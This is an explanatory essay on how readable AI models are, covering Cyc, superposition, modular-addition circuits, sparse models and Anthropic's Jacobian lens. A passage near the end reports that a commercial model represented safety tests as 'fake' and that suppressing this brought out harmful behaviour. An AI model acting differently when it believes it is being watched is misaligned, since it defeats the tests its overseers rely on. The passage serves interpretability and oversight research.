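A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks deep networks are hard to read mainly because they are learned. An engineer who decides in advance what each unit will mean, and sets the weights by hand, gets a readable network, such as the counting network for the staircase light. The commenter argues that people find logic and probability models easier to read because they usually have in mind ones that a person designed. Comparing a hand-drawn diagram with a trained network therefore changes both the type of model and whether it was designed or learned. Another commenter adds that if an algorithm produced an accurate Bayesian network with a billion intermediate nodes, nobody would have time to label them all.

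### Equal size and equal task

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with the main point but says in a comment that Wentworth's title is too strong. He finds it plausible that a probabilistic program would need far fewer unlabeled parameters than a deep network for the same task. If the program needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, he thinks the network is obviously less interpretable. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, the ratio is the same and the network may still be less interpretable in some literal sense, but in practice nobody can read either of them. He would have preferred a title saying that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

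We can compare how easy models are to read at *equal size*, for example by giving a neural network and a Bayesian network a billion unnamed parts each. Or we can compare them on an *equal task*, requiring the same accuracy and letting each model be as large as it needs to be. Wentworth's argument is most convincing at equal size. Byrnes's reply is about equal tasks, which is the comparison that matters to a hospital or a bank choosing a model.

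When models are compared on the same task, which one is easier to understand depends on the task. The additive model for pneumonia was readable and about as accurate as the networks. For the staircase light with twenty switches, the tree is so much larger than the network that a person has more hope of understanding the network.

A probabilistic model may still be a little easier to interpret than a neural network of the same size. One commenter argues that researchers would take a huge step forward if they discovered that a neural network was running a known method of Bayesian inference over a big Bayesian network, even if they couldn't interpret any of the nodes. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way, and has fewer kinds of computation to worry about. Wentworth grants that such models may be somewhat more interpretable, but thinks that most of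 the work still lies in matching their internal parts to the world.

### Blaming the domain

1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, goes further and says that the difficulty comes from what a model learns about, and has little to do with matrices. An image network builds up from detectors for lines and curves to detectors for eyes and faces. Text covers much more than images do, because people write about things that exist, might exist or couldn't exist. In 1a3orn's view, any other kind of model trained on all human text until it predicted the next word as well as GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 language model) would obviously be no simpler inside, because it would have to represent just as much of the world.

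Researchers have worked out completely how some small networks do narrow tasks, so layers of matrices don't by themselves make a model unreadable. The post also compares networks with brains, the only other generally intelligent systems we know of. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, while a network's operations are synchronized. Measuring the strength of one synapse could take a huge effort, but anyone with a network's file can copy it and read every weight exactly.

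Nobody can test the claim about GPT-4 directly, because no other kind of model predicts text that well. On smaller tasks, a strong version of the claim looks wrong. The pneumonia models all did the same task about equally well, but a doctor could judge the rules one at a time, while the neural network was difficult to inspect. The domain determines how much a model has to represent, but the kind of model can still make it harder to find out how that information is represented.

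### Writing the facts in or learning them

Byrnes poses a dilemma to people who want a readable alternative to deep learning. The first question is whether programmers will write a fact such as "tires are usually black" into the source code.

If programmers write by hand that tires are black, they also have to write that muddy tires don't look black, that some types of tire were never black, and so on for everything else the system needs to know. Byrnes expects the resulting program to be too long and complicated for anybody to follow. If they don't, the source code must define an algorithm that learns these things. That algorithm might well be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, an earlier language model with 175 billion parameters. What the algorithm learns will be a large unlabeled structure. A line stating that node 484,280,985 connects to node 687,664,334 with weight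 0.034 is no clearer in a causal diagram than in a neural network. Byrnes doesn't think making the model small would solve the problem either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word, even if it used none to store facts about tires.

Some people reply that a complicated system can still be easy to check if its builders restrict how they build it. For example, a simple program can start with any positive whole number, repeatedly halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and stop when it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this program stops for every starting number (the Collatz conjecture). But a programmer who only uses loops with a fixed number of repetitions can easily prove that every program she writes will stop. On this view, it is a mistake to train a model without restricting what kind of computation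 it can learn, and then try to prove things about the result.

Applied to learning, this would mean an algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format. We might not be able to read all of its billion concepts, but we would know where it stores its beliefs, how it updates them and how it chooses actions. The dilemma overlooks the possibility that a system can learn its facts and still have a structure that people designed. Current language models, however, mix knowledge and decision-making in the same weights, and nobody has shown that a system that separates the two could match them.

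In the comments on Wentworth's post, someone who works on probabilistic programming gives examples of large models that stay readable: the Unity game engine (physical objects), Pixar's RenderMan (how light forms an image), and GLEAMviz (epidemics). No single person may understand all of such a program, but people designed it and can keep improving it, so size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. These programs have an easier subject, though. A few laws of optics cover an enormous number of scenes, but no short law covers the color of tires, the rules of etiquette, and mathematicians' tricks.

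The same commenter hopes computers will learn to write programs like these. The commenter thinks such programs might perform worse than deep networks on some tasks, such as recognizing low-level visual patterns, but not on others, such as learning how the parts of furniture fit together. Byrnes agrees that learned programs would probably be easier to read, but he worries that a program modeling the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than the small examples researchers have built so far, and that people couldn't read it either.

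### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the best-known attempt to write the facts in. The computer scientist Doug Lenat launched it in 1984 to give computers common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of what his staff typed in: you have to be awake to eat, you can't remember events that haven't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then the project had taken 100 person-years of work, and the staff had written about a million statements by hand, covering roughly 100,000 general concepts.

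In 2016, after 31 years of work, Cyc's developers said it was ready for use, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project had 30 million rules after 40 years and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years. If all of that went into writing rules, each rule cost about $7 and took about eight minutes. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent.

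Lenat never meant to write all of Cyc's knowledge by hand. In passages from Liu in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicts that once Cyc has enough hand-written knowledge, it will start learning by reading texts and running experiments. So even the plan for Cyc ended with a learning system, and Byrnes's question about who could read what it learned would have come up eventually.

Cyc's supporters judge it more favorably. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who calls Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic methods can capture significant portions of common sense. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that even a long chain of reasoning in such a system remains interpretable, because a user can see every step and check where each piece of knowledge came from. No one can inspect the weights of a language model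 in this way.

But a person who can check one chain of reasoning can't necessarily predict what the system will conclude next. Reading 30 million rules at ten seconds each would take more than 40 working years, and the reader would still have to work out how they combine. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that Cyc needs many reasoners, programs that draw conclusions from the rules, to get useful knowledge out of it. catpolice, an anonymous commenter who describes working on Cyc, wrote that much of its output on real projects came from hand-crafted algorithms. The commenter called the code "the biggest mess I have ever seen", with duplicate systems written 20 years apart and nothing to show which of them still worked. One person's account is weak evidence, but it fits Byrnes's expectation about hand-written programs.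 Because Cyc is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check either description.

Cyc is therefore better evidence about capability than about readability. Forty years of writing facts by hand didn't produce general intelligence, although one project isn't enough to prove that the method could never work. Cyc also never did what large language models do, so we can't compare how readable the two are on the same task.

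### A theorem about prediction

People who think that capable systems must be inscrutable sometimes cite a mathematical result from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on it is always right. The *complexity* K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proves that if a predictor p learns *every* sequence of complexity up to n, then

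K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. In other words, a predictor that can handle all sequences up to a high complexity must be about that complex itself.

In the proof, an opponent always writes the opposite of the predictor's guess. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The opponent writes 1. The predictor now guesses 1, so the opponent writes 0, then 1 again, and the predictor is wrong at every step of the sequence 101010…. A predictor that instead guesses that the symbols will alternate would fail on 1111…, which is also simple. To produce such a sequence, the opponent needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, and every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

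The theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including ones that an opponent designed to defeat them, so it doesn't prove that a system able to predict a complicated world must be complicated too. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a long random string is followed by nothing but zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right every time after the random part ends.

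Legg also describes one fixed, short predictor that learns any sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches what it has seen, and copies the next symbol from the first of them in a fixed ordering. This is far too slow to use, but the theorem doesn't limit computing time. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor, and we have little reason to think that ordinary text or medical records are among them.

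None of this determines what a person can read. Legg's short predictor takes a few lines to describe, but we can't tell from those lines which program it will end up copying for a particular sequence. Similarly, a person can read the code for gradient descent without learning how the trained network will work. A long program, meanwhile, may consist of many simple parts, like a telephone directory. Legg does expect highly complex predictors to be very hard to analyze mathematically, and proves that beyond some value of n, probably around 1,000, a given formal system can't prove of *any* particular predictor that it learns every sequence up to complexity n. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses applicants' addresses doesn't need that kind of guarantee.

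### What people do with a model they can read

So far the dispute has been about whether a person *could* read a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people actually do when they have a readable one. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, they asked participants to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. The smaller version of the model was

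price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

and the larger version had six more terms. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the model's prediction, which makes four groups in all. The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded prediction in nearly every case. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, and not from how good it was.

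The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group who had no model. People who saw the two-term formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-term model as a black box. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

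The researchers also made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives full value to each bathroom even when there is only one bedroom, so it prices the apartment at $1,516,000, which is far too high. Participants who could see the formula, and so could have spotted this flaw, stayed closer to the model's price than those who couldn't see it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about three times in a thousand. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the American median, gave similar results.

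In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and then had a chance to revise them. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has given the prediction a weight of one half. People gave about the same weight to the two-term formula's predictions as to the eight-term black box's. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people in the earlier experiments, and that making an estimate first had led people in this one to look at the apartment itself.

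They tested this on another 800 people by showing half of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the overpriced apartments. With it, there was no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

These experiments do not directly test deep networks, because the model was always linear. But they test the effect of size unusually cleanly, because the task and the predictions stayed the same. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. Lipton had argued that a linear model can be too big to simulate, and for these participants eight terms were already too many. The researchers warn that they tested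 only one model in one domain, and that experts or data scientists might behave differently.

The researchers themselves easily found a fault using the formula. They saw from the $350,000 coefficient that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that error. They write that doing this would have been harder with a black box.

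## How networks store what they learn, and how much researchers have read back

The researchers in the apartment experiments could find a fault in their model because each coefficient multiplied a named quantity. The weights inside a deep network have no such labels, but researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They look for features (the properties of the input that a network represents) and circuits (the connected parts that carry out a particular computation). If they succeeded completely, a hospital or a bank would have much less reason to care whether deep networks start out harder to read than other models.

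Some individual hidden units, or *neurons*, have a clear meaning. For example, one well-studied image network has neurons that respond to curves. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They explain this by superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping patterns across its neurons because it can use far more features than it has neurons.

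### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to draw. In one experiment, the input x is a list of five made-up features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise has a value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into two hidden numbers, h, and then recover all five features from them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's arrow in the plane. The network adds up the arrows of the active features to get h. To recover a feature, it measures how far h points along that feature's arrow, adds an adjustable constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero.

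If the features are active all the time, training gives the two most important ones perpendicular arrows and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it keeps all five, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighboring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart, and non-neighbors are 144° apart. If every arrow has length 1, two features overlap by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is about 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for non-neighbors. The table shows the reading for each feature before the network adds the constant and applies the ReLU.

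| Fully active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and adding a constant of −0.31 removes the two false readings for its neighbors. The constant also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69, which slightly longer arrows can make up for. The same constant gives exactly the right answer when features 1 and 2 are both active. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, the sum of their arrows points in the same direction as the arrow for feature 2. The network then outputs a positive value for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3.

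The network can tolerate this if it rarely happens. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in 81% of inputs. That share falls to about 8% if each is active 10% of the time, and to about one input in a thousand if each is active 1% of the time. When features are rarely active, the network gains three extra features on nearly every input where they matter, but it occasionally mixes features up.

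Elhage and colleagues show that without the nonlinear step, the ReLU, a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because it can't remove any of the interference between features. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions makes room for many more features.

One hidden number may therefore have no single meaning. Suppose that feature 1's arrow points along the horizontal axis. The horizontal number is then 0.31 when feature 2 is fully active, when feature 5 is fully active, or when feature 1 is active at 31% of its full strength. The vertical number differs in each case, so the information is still in the network, but it is stored in directions. To read it, someone has to find the directions and then work out what each stands for, the labeling job that Wentworth thinks every large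 model requires.

It is less clear how well the pentagon describes real networks. Elhage and colleagues warn that some of their geometry may occur only in toy models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the arrangement changes with the training objective, and features that tend to occur together can form clusters or cycles instead. Trained language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, so a list of single directions would omit them or describe them badly. Nobody yet knows how common such cases are.

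### A network that adds by rotation

The best-understood trained network adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because we add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this with 113 in place of 12. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its attention layer moves information between positions in the input, and a layer of 512 neurons then processes the result. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

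The researchers did not program in a method. When they examined the trained weights, they found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It combines these to find the point for a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
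3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. It does all this for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would be risky. With k = 14, eight steps go almost exactly once around the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore gets nearly full marks. The other frequencies correct this, as we can see by counting all five equally:

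| | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The formula with five frequencies explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas, the network's *loss* (a measure of error that also counts how confident the network is) rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

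The first of these tests only compares outputs, so an imitation of the kind Rudin warns about could pass it. The deletions are better evidence because they show that the network gets its answers from the five frequencies and that the remaining parts of its output scores make those answers slightly worse.

The account still left 79 neurons without a good formula, and it described what the layer computes better than how the ReLUs compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) fills much of that second gap for networks trained on this task. It treats each neuron as one strip in an estimate of the area under a curve, so the whole layer approximates an integral. It uses this to derive a limit on the layer's error that holds for every input, without testing each one. The result is close to a complete mechanism, which the worst-case results of Barceló and colleagues don't rule out because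 this network turned out to be very regular.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Early in training, Nanda and colleagues' network got all its training examples right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

From the accuracy alone, it looks as if the network suddenly discovered how to add. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier. They measured how well the network did on all pairs using *only* its five final frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples *without* them. These measurements divide the training into three periods:

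- *Up to pass 1,400*, the network memorizes. It handles the training examples just as well without the five frequencies.
- *From 1,400 to 9,400*, the rotation circuit forms. The network relies on it more and more for the training examples, but still does badly on the other pairs.
- *From 9,400 to 14,000*, the memorized answers disappear from the weights, and the error on the other pairs drops.

The researchers had trained the network with weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights. The rotation circuit needs smaller weights than a store of memorized answers, so weight decay favors it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks never grokked. With enough training data, the delay vanished. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the explanation to simpler two-layer networks and traces how their frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

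Inspecting the network therefore revealed a working mechanism thousands of passes before a test on new examples could have, but only in hindsight, because the measurements use the frequencies the finished network ended up with. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the change will come.

### Another network, another algorithm?

Two networks trained on the same task may work differently, so reading one may not explain the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where they trained transformers to add modulo 59 instead of 113. A standard transformer learned the rotation method, which they call Clock. A version with its attention fixed to weight the two inputs equally learned a different method, which they call Pizza.

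Pizza is easiest to see on an ordinary clock face. Take two numbers and mark the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8, the answer is always 1, and all four midpoints lie on one line through the center of the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if it were finding the right slice of a pizza. Its score for an answer c is approximately

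|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are and is zero when they are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

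For each circle on its own, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Clock requires multiplying the two inputs together, which attention makes possible, while Pizza requires only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. The whole network gets every answer right with either method, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one it uses, just as we couldn't tell the two XOR networks apart that way.

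Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from fixed to normal. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a point that depended on their width, and some seemed to use a mixture. Other networks used neither method. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy placed the numbers on circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of them for future work. Many of these networks had unusual attention and the cutoff for "circular" was strict, so the figures may exaggerate the variety among ordinary transformers. Still, most of the networks that solved the task remained unexplained, even though it is one of the simplest that researchers study.

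McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argued that both are versions of a procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and the groups share only one number. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but a frequency can do roughly the same job as a remainder. With k = 14, the right answer is hard to tell from answers 8 or 16 away. At other frequencies, it is hard to tell from other groups of answers, and only the right answer scores well at all of them. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,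 and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the Clock and Pizza architectures store numbers in equivalent shapes and run the same algorithm.

Part of the disagreement is over how much detail a description should include. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that different circuits can implement the same abstract algorithm, just as two programs can search a maze in the same order but store their lists differently. Someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes may need to know which circuit it uses, because a single Pizza circle, unlike a single Clock circle, fails on opposite numbers.

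McCracken and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt at a unified explanation, which gave one method for both modular addition and combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). Other researchers then trained networks on permutations under identical conditions, analyzed them, and found different circuits. Both groups could see every weight, so even complete access to a small network doesn't guarantee that people will agree on how it works.

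### Finding features in language models

Language models have far more features than an adding network, and nobody has a list of them. The main tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the numbers inside the language model. One half converts those numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the other half approximately rebuilds the original numbers from that list. In the pentagon example, it would turn the two hidden numbers back into five features. For a language model, the list can have millions of entries, and researchers guess what each entry stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

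The rebuilt numbers never match the originals exactly, and the difference is called the *reconstruction error*. An explanation made of these features leaves out anything the model computes with the missing part. Researchers also still have to find out how the features work together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that Samuel Marks and colleagues needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behavior with circuits built from such features. A circuit that large is too complex for a person to follow, even if they can interpret a single node in it.

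Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 to make such circuits smaller. They replace some of the model's layers with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then trace which features influenced which others while the model handled one particular prompt. The method works on commercial models and on many kinds of behavior. Gao and colleagues describe two weaknesses. It doesn't fully explain attention, so a graph may show that information moved from one word to another without showing why the model looked there. And the connections between features are so noisy when taken over all prompts that researchers have to trace each prompt separately. An attribution graph is thus a partial description of one answer, and the next prompt may need a new one. (Gao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had some reason to stress the faults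 of this one.)

### Training a network to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep networks from becoming tangled during training. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text.

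For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the sparse model, or "circuit", that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. They did the same with ordinary, "dense" models that predict code about equally well, and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting just the circuit from a sparse model ruined its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

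This result counts against 1a3orn's view that the difficulty comes almost entirely from the domain. The sparse and dense models learned from the same kind of data and did the same tasks about equally well, so the domain can't explain why the dense model's circuits were 16 times larger. At least some of the difficulty comes from the way ordinary training spreads a computation over many weights.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size.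 They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Part of the attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This is a complete mechanism for the task, but its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model and the task uses only nine of them, so those parts may also do other things.

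Another circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket, averages this signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list (a list inside a list). Two opening brackets in 20 tokens (words, symbols or pieces of words) give an average of 0.1. In 200 tokens, they give 0.01, which is less than a single bracket gives in 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read, also failed on long lists.

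As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, people found a fault by reading a model.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. Gao and colleagues could describe two copying steps in this circuit, but they had less success separating its parts. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The explainable share of *all* weights is even larger, but mainly because zero weights need no explanation.

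Reading dense models would be more useful, since those are the ones people use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model next to a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case researchers could not find a circuit short enough for a person to read.

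### Reading words from a commercial model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, a method that works on a full-sized commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and doesn't try to recover whole circuits. At each position in a text, a language model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and the last layer turns the list into a score for every token the model could produce next. The Jacobian lens estimates which tokens the numbers in a middle layer tend to promote.

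To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a small change in a middle layer's numbers would alter the final layer's numbers, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final numbers) / ∂(middle numbers)

Multiplying the middle numbers by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of tokens. Because J is averaged over many prompts, a pattern that raises the score for "done" in only a few contexts will barely affect the list, but one that does so across many contexts will put "done" near the top.

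In one example, the prompt was to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model counted to five. In its middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a hidden instruction in search results.

When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model represented the situation as a test. Removing those patterns sometimes brought out harmful behavior that had not appeared before. The patterns therefore affect what the model does, which a safety team that read only the model's answers would have missed.

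Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these patterns to the small part of brain activity that a person can describe and use deliberately. The full paper limits the comparison to how the information functions and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens gives a partial description by design. Its basic form covers only single-token concepts, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the patterns it can detect. It also shows which words a pattern promotes, but not how earlier layers produced the pattern. An auditor learns something important about a safety test from seeing "fake" in the readout, but can't conclude from a readout with nothing suspicious that there is nothing to find.

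## The case that data and scale explain learning

Even if researchers understood how every circuit in a trained network worked, they would still have to explain why training produced a network that does well on new inputs. One explanation is that this ability comes mostly from the data. On this view, a learner needs only weak, general assumptions and a huge number of examples, and the details of its design mainly affect how much computing it needs.

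### A trillion words

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) made this case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, when translation programs consisted mostly of large tables of memorized phrases. Their employer, Google, had released counts of word sequences up to five words long from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and nobody had labeled its grammar. But it was a million times larger than the carefully annotated collection one of them had used as a student, and the three thought its size outweighed these drawbacks.

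"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that memorizing is a good policy when there is a lot of text to learn from. Language models at the time stored how often each short sequence of words occurred and used the counts to estimate which word would come next. Programmers added general rules, such as rules for dates and numbers, only when they worked better than the memorized phrases. The approach worked for pictures too. Hays and Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted car from a photo and fills the hole with a piece of another photo. It worked poorly with thousands of photos to choose from, but quite well with millions.

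Halevy and colleagues argue that people care about only a finite number of distinctions. For many tasks, a billion or so examples come close to covering every case that matters, so a program with that many examples hardly needs to generalize.

The number of examples can't explain this by itself. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ different five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most about 10¹² of them. The tables worked because people keep using the same tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Researchers also had to handle sequences that never appeared in the text, since a sequence with a count of zero can still occur. They added a mild inductive bias by moving a little probability from the sequences that had occurred to those that hadn't, often based on how common the shorter sequences inside them were.

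Some of the advice has aged badly. Halevy and colleagues recommended relying on the words people already have, rather than having programs invent their own abstract concepts. Large language models also learn from web text, but they build their own abstract features and do far more than the phrase tables could. They also use much more computing, so we can't tell from this history how much of the improvement came from the new kind of model.

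### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes the program.

In chess, many researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced early programs that looked for edges or cylinders.

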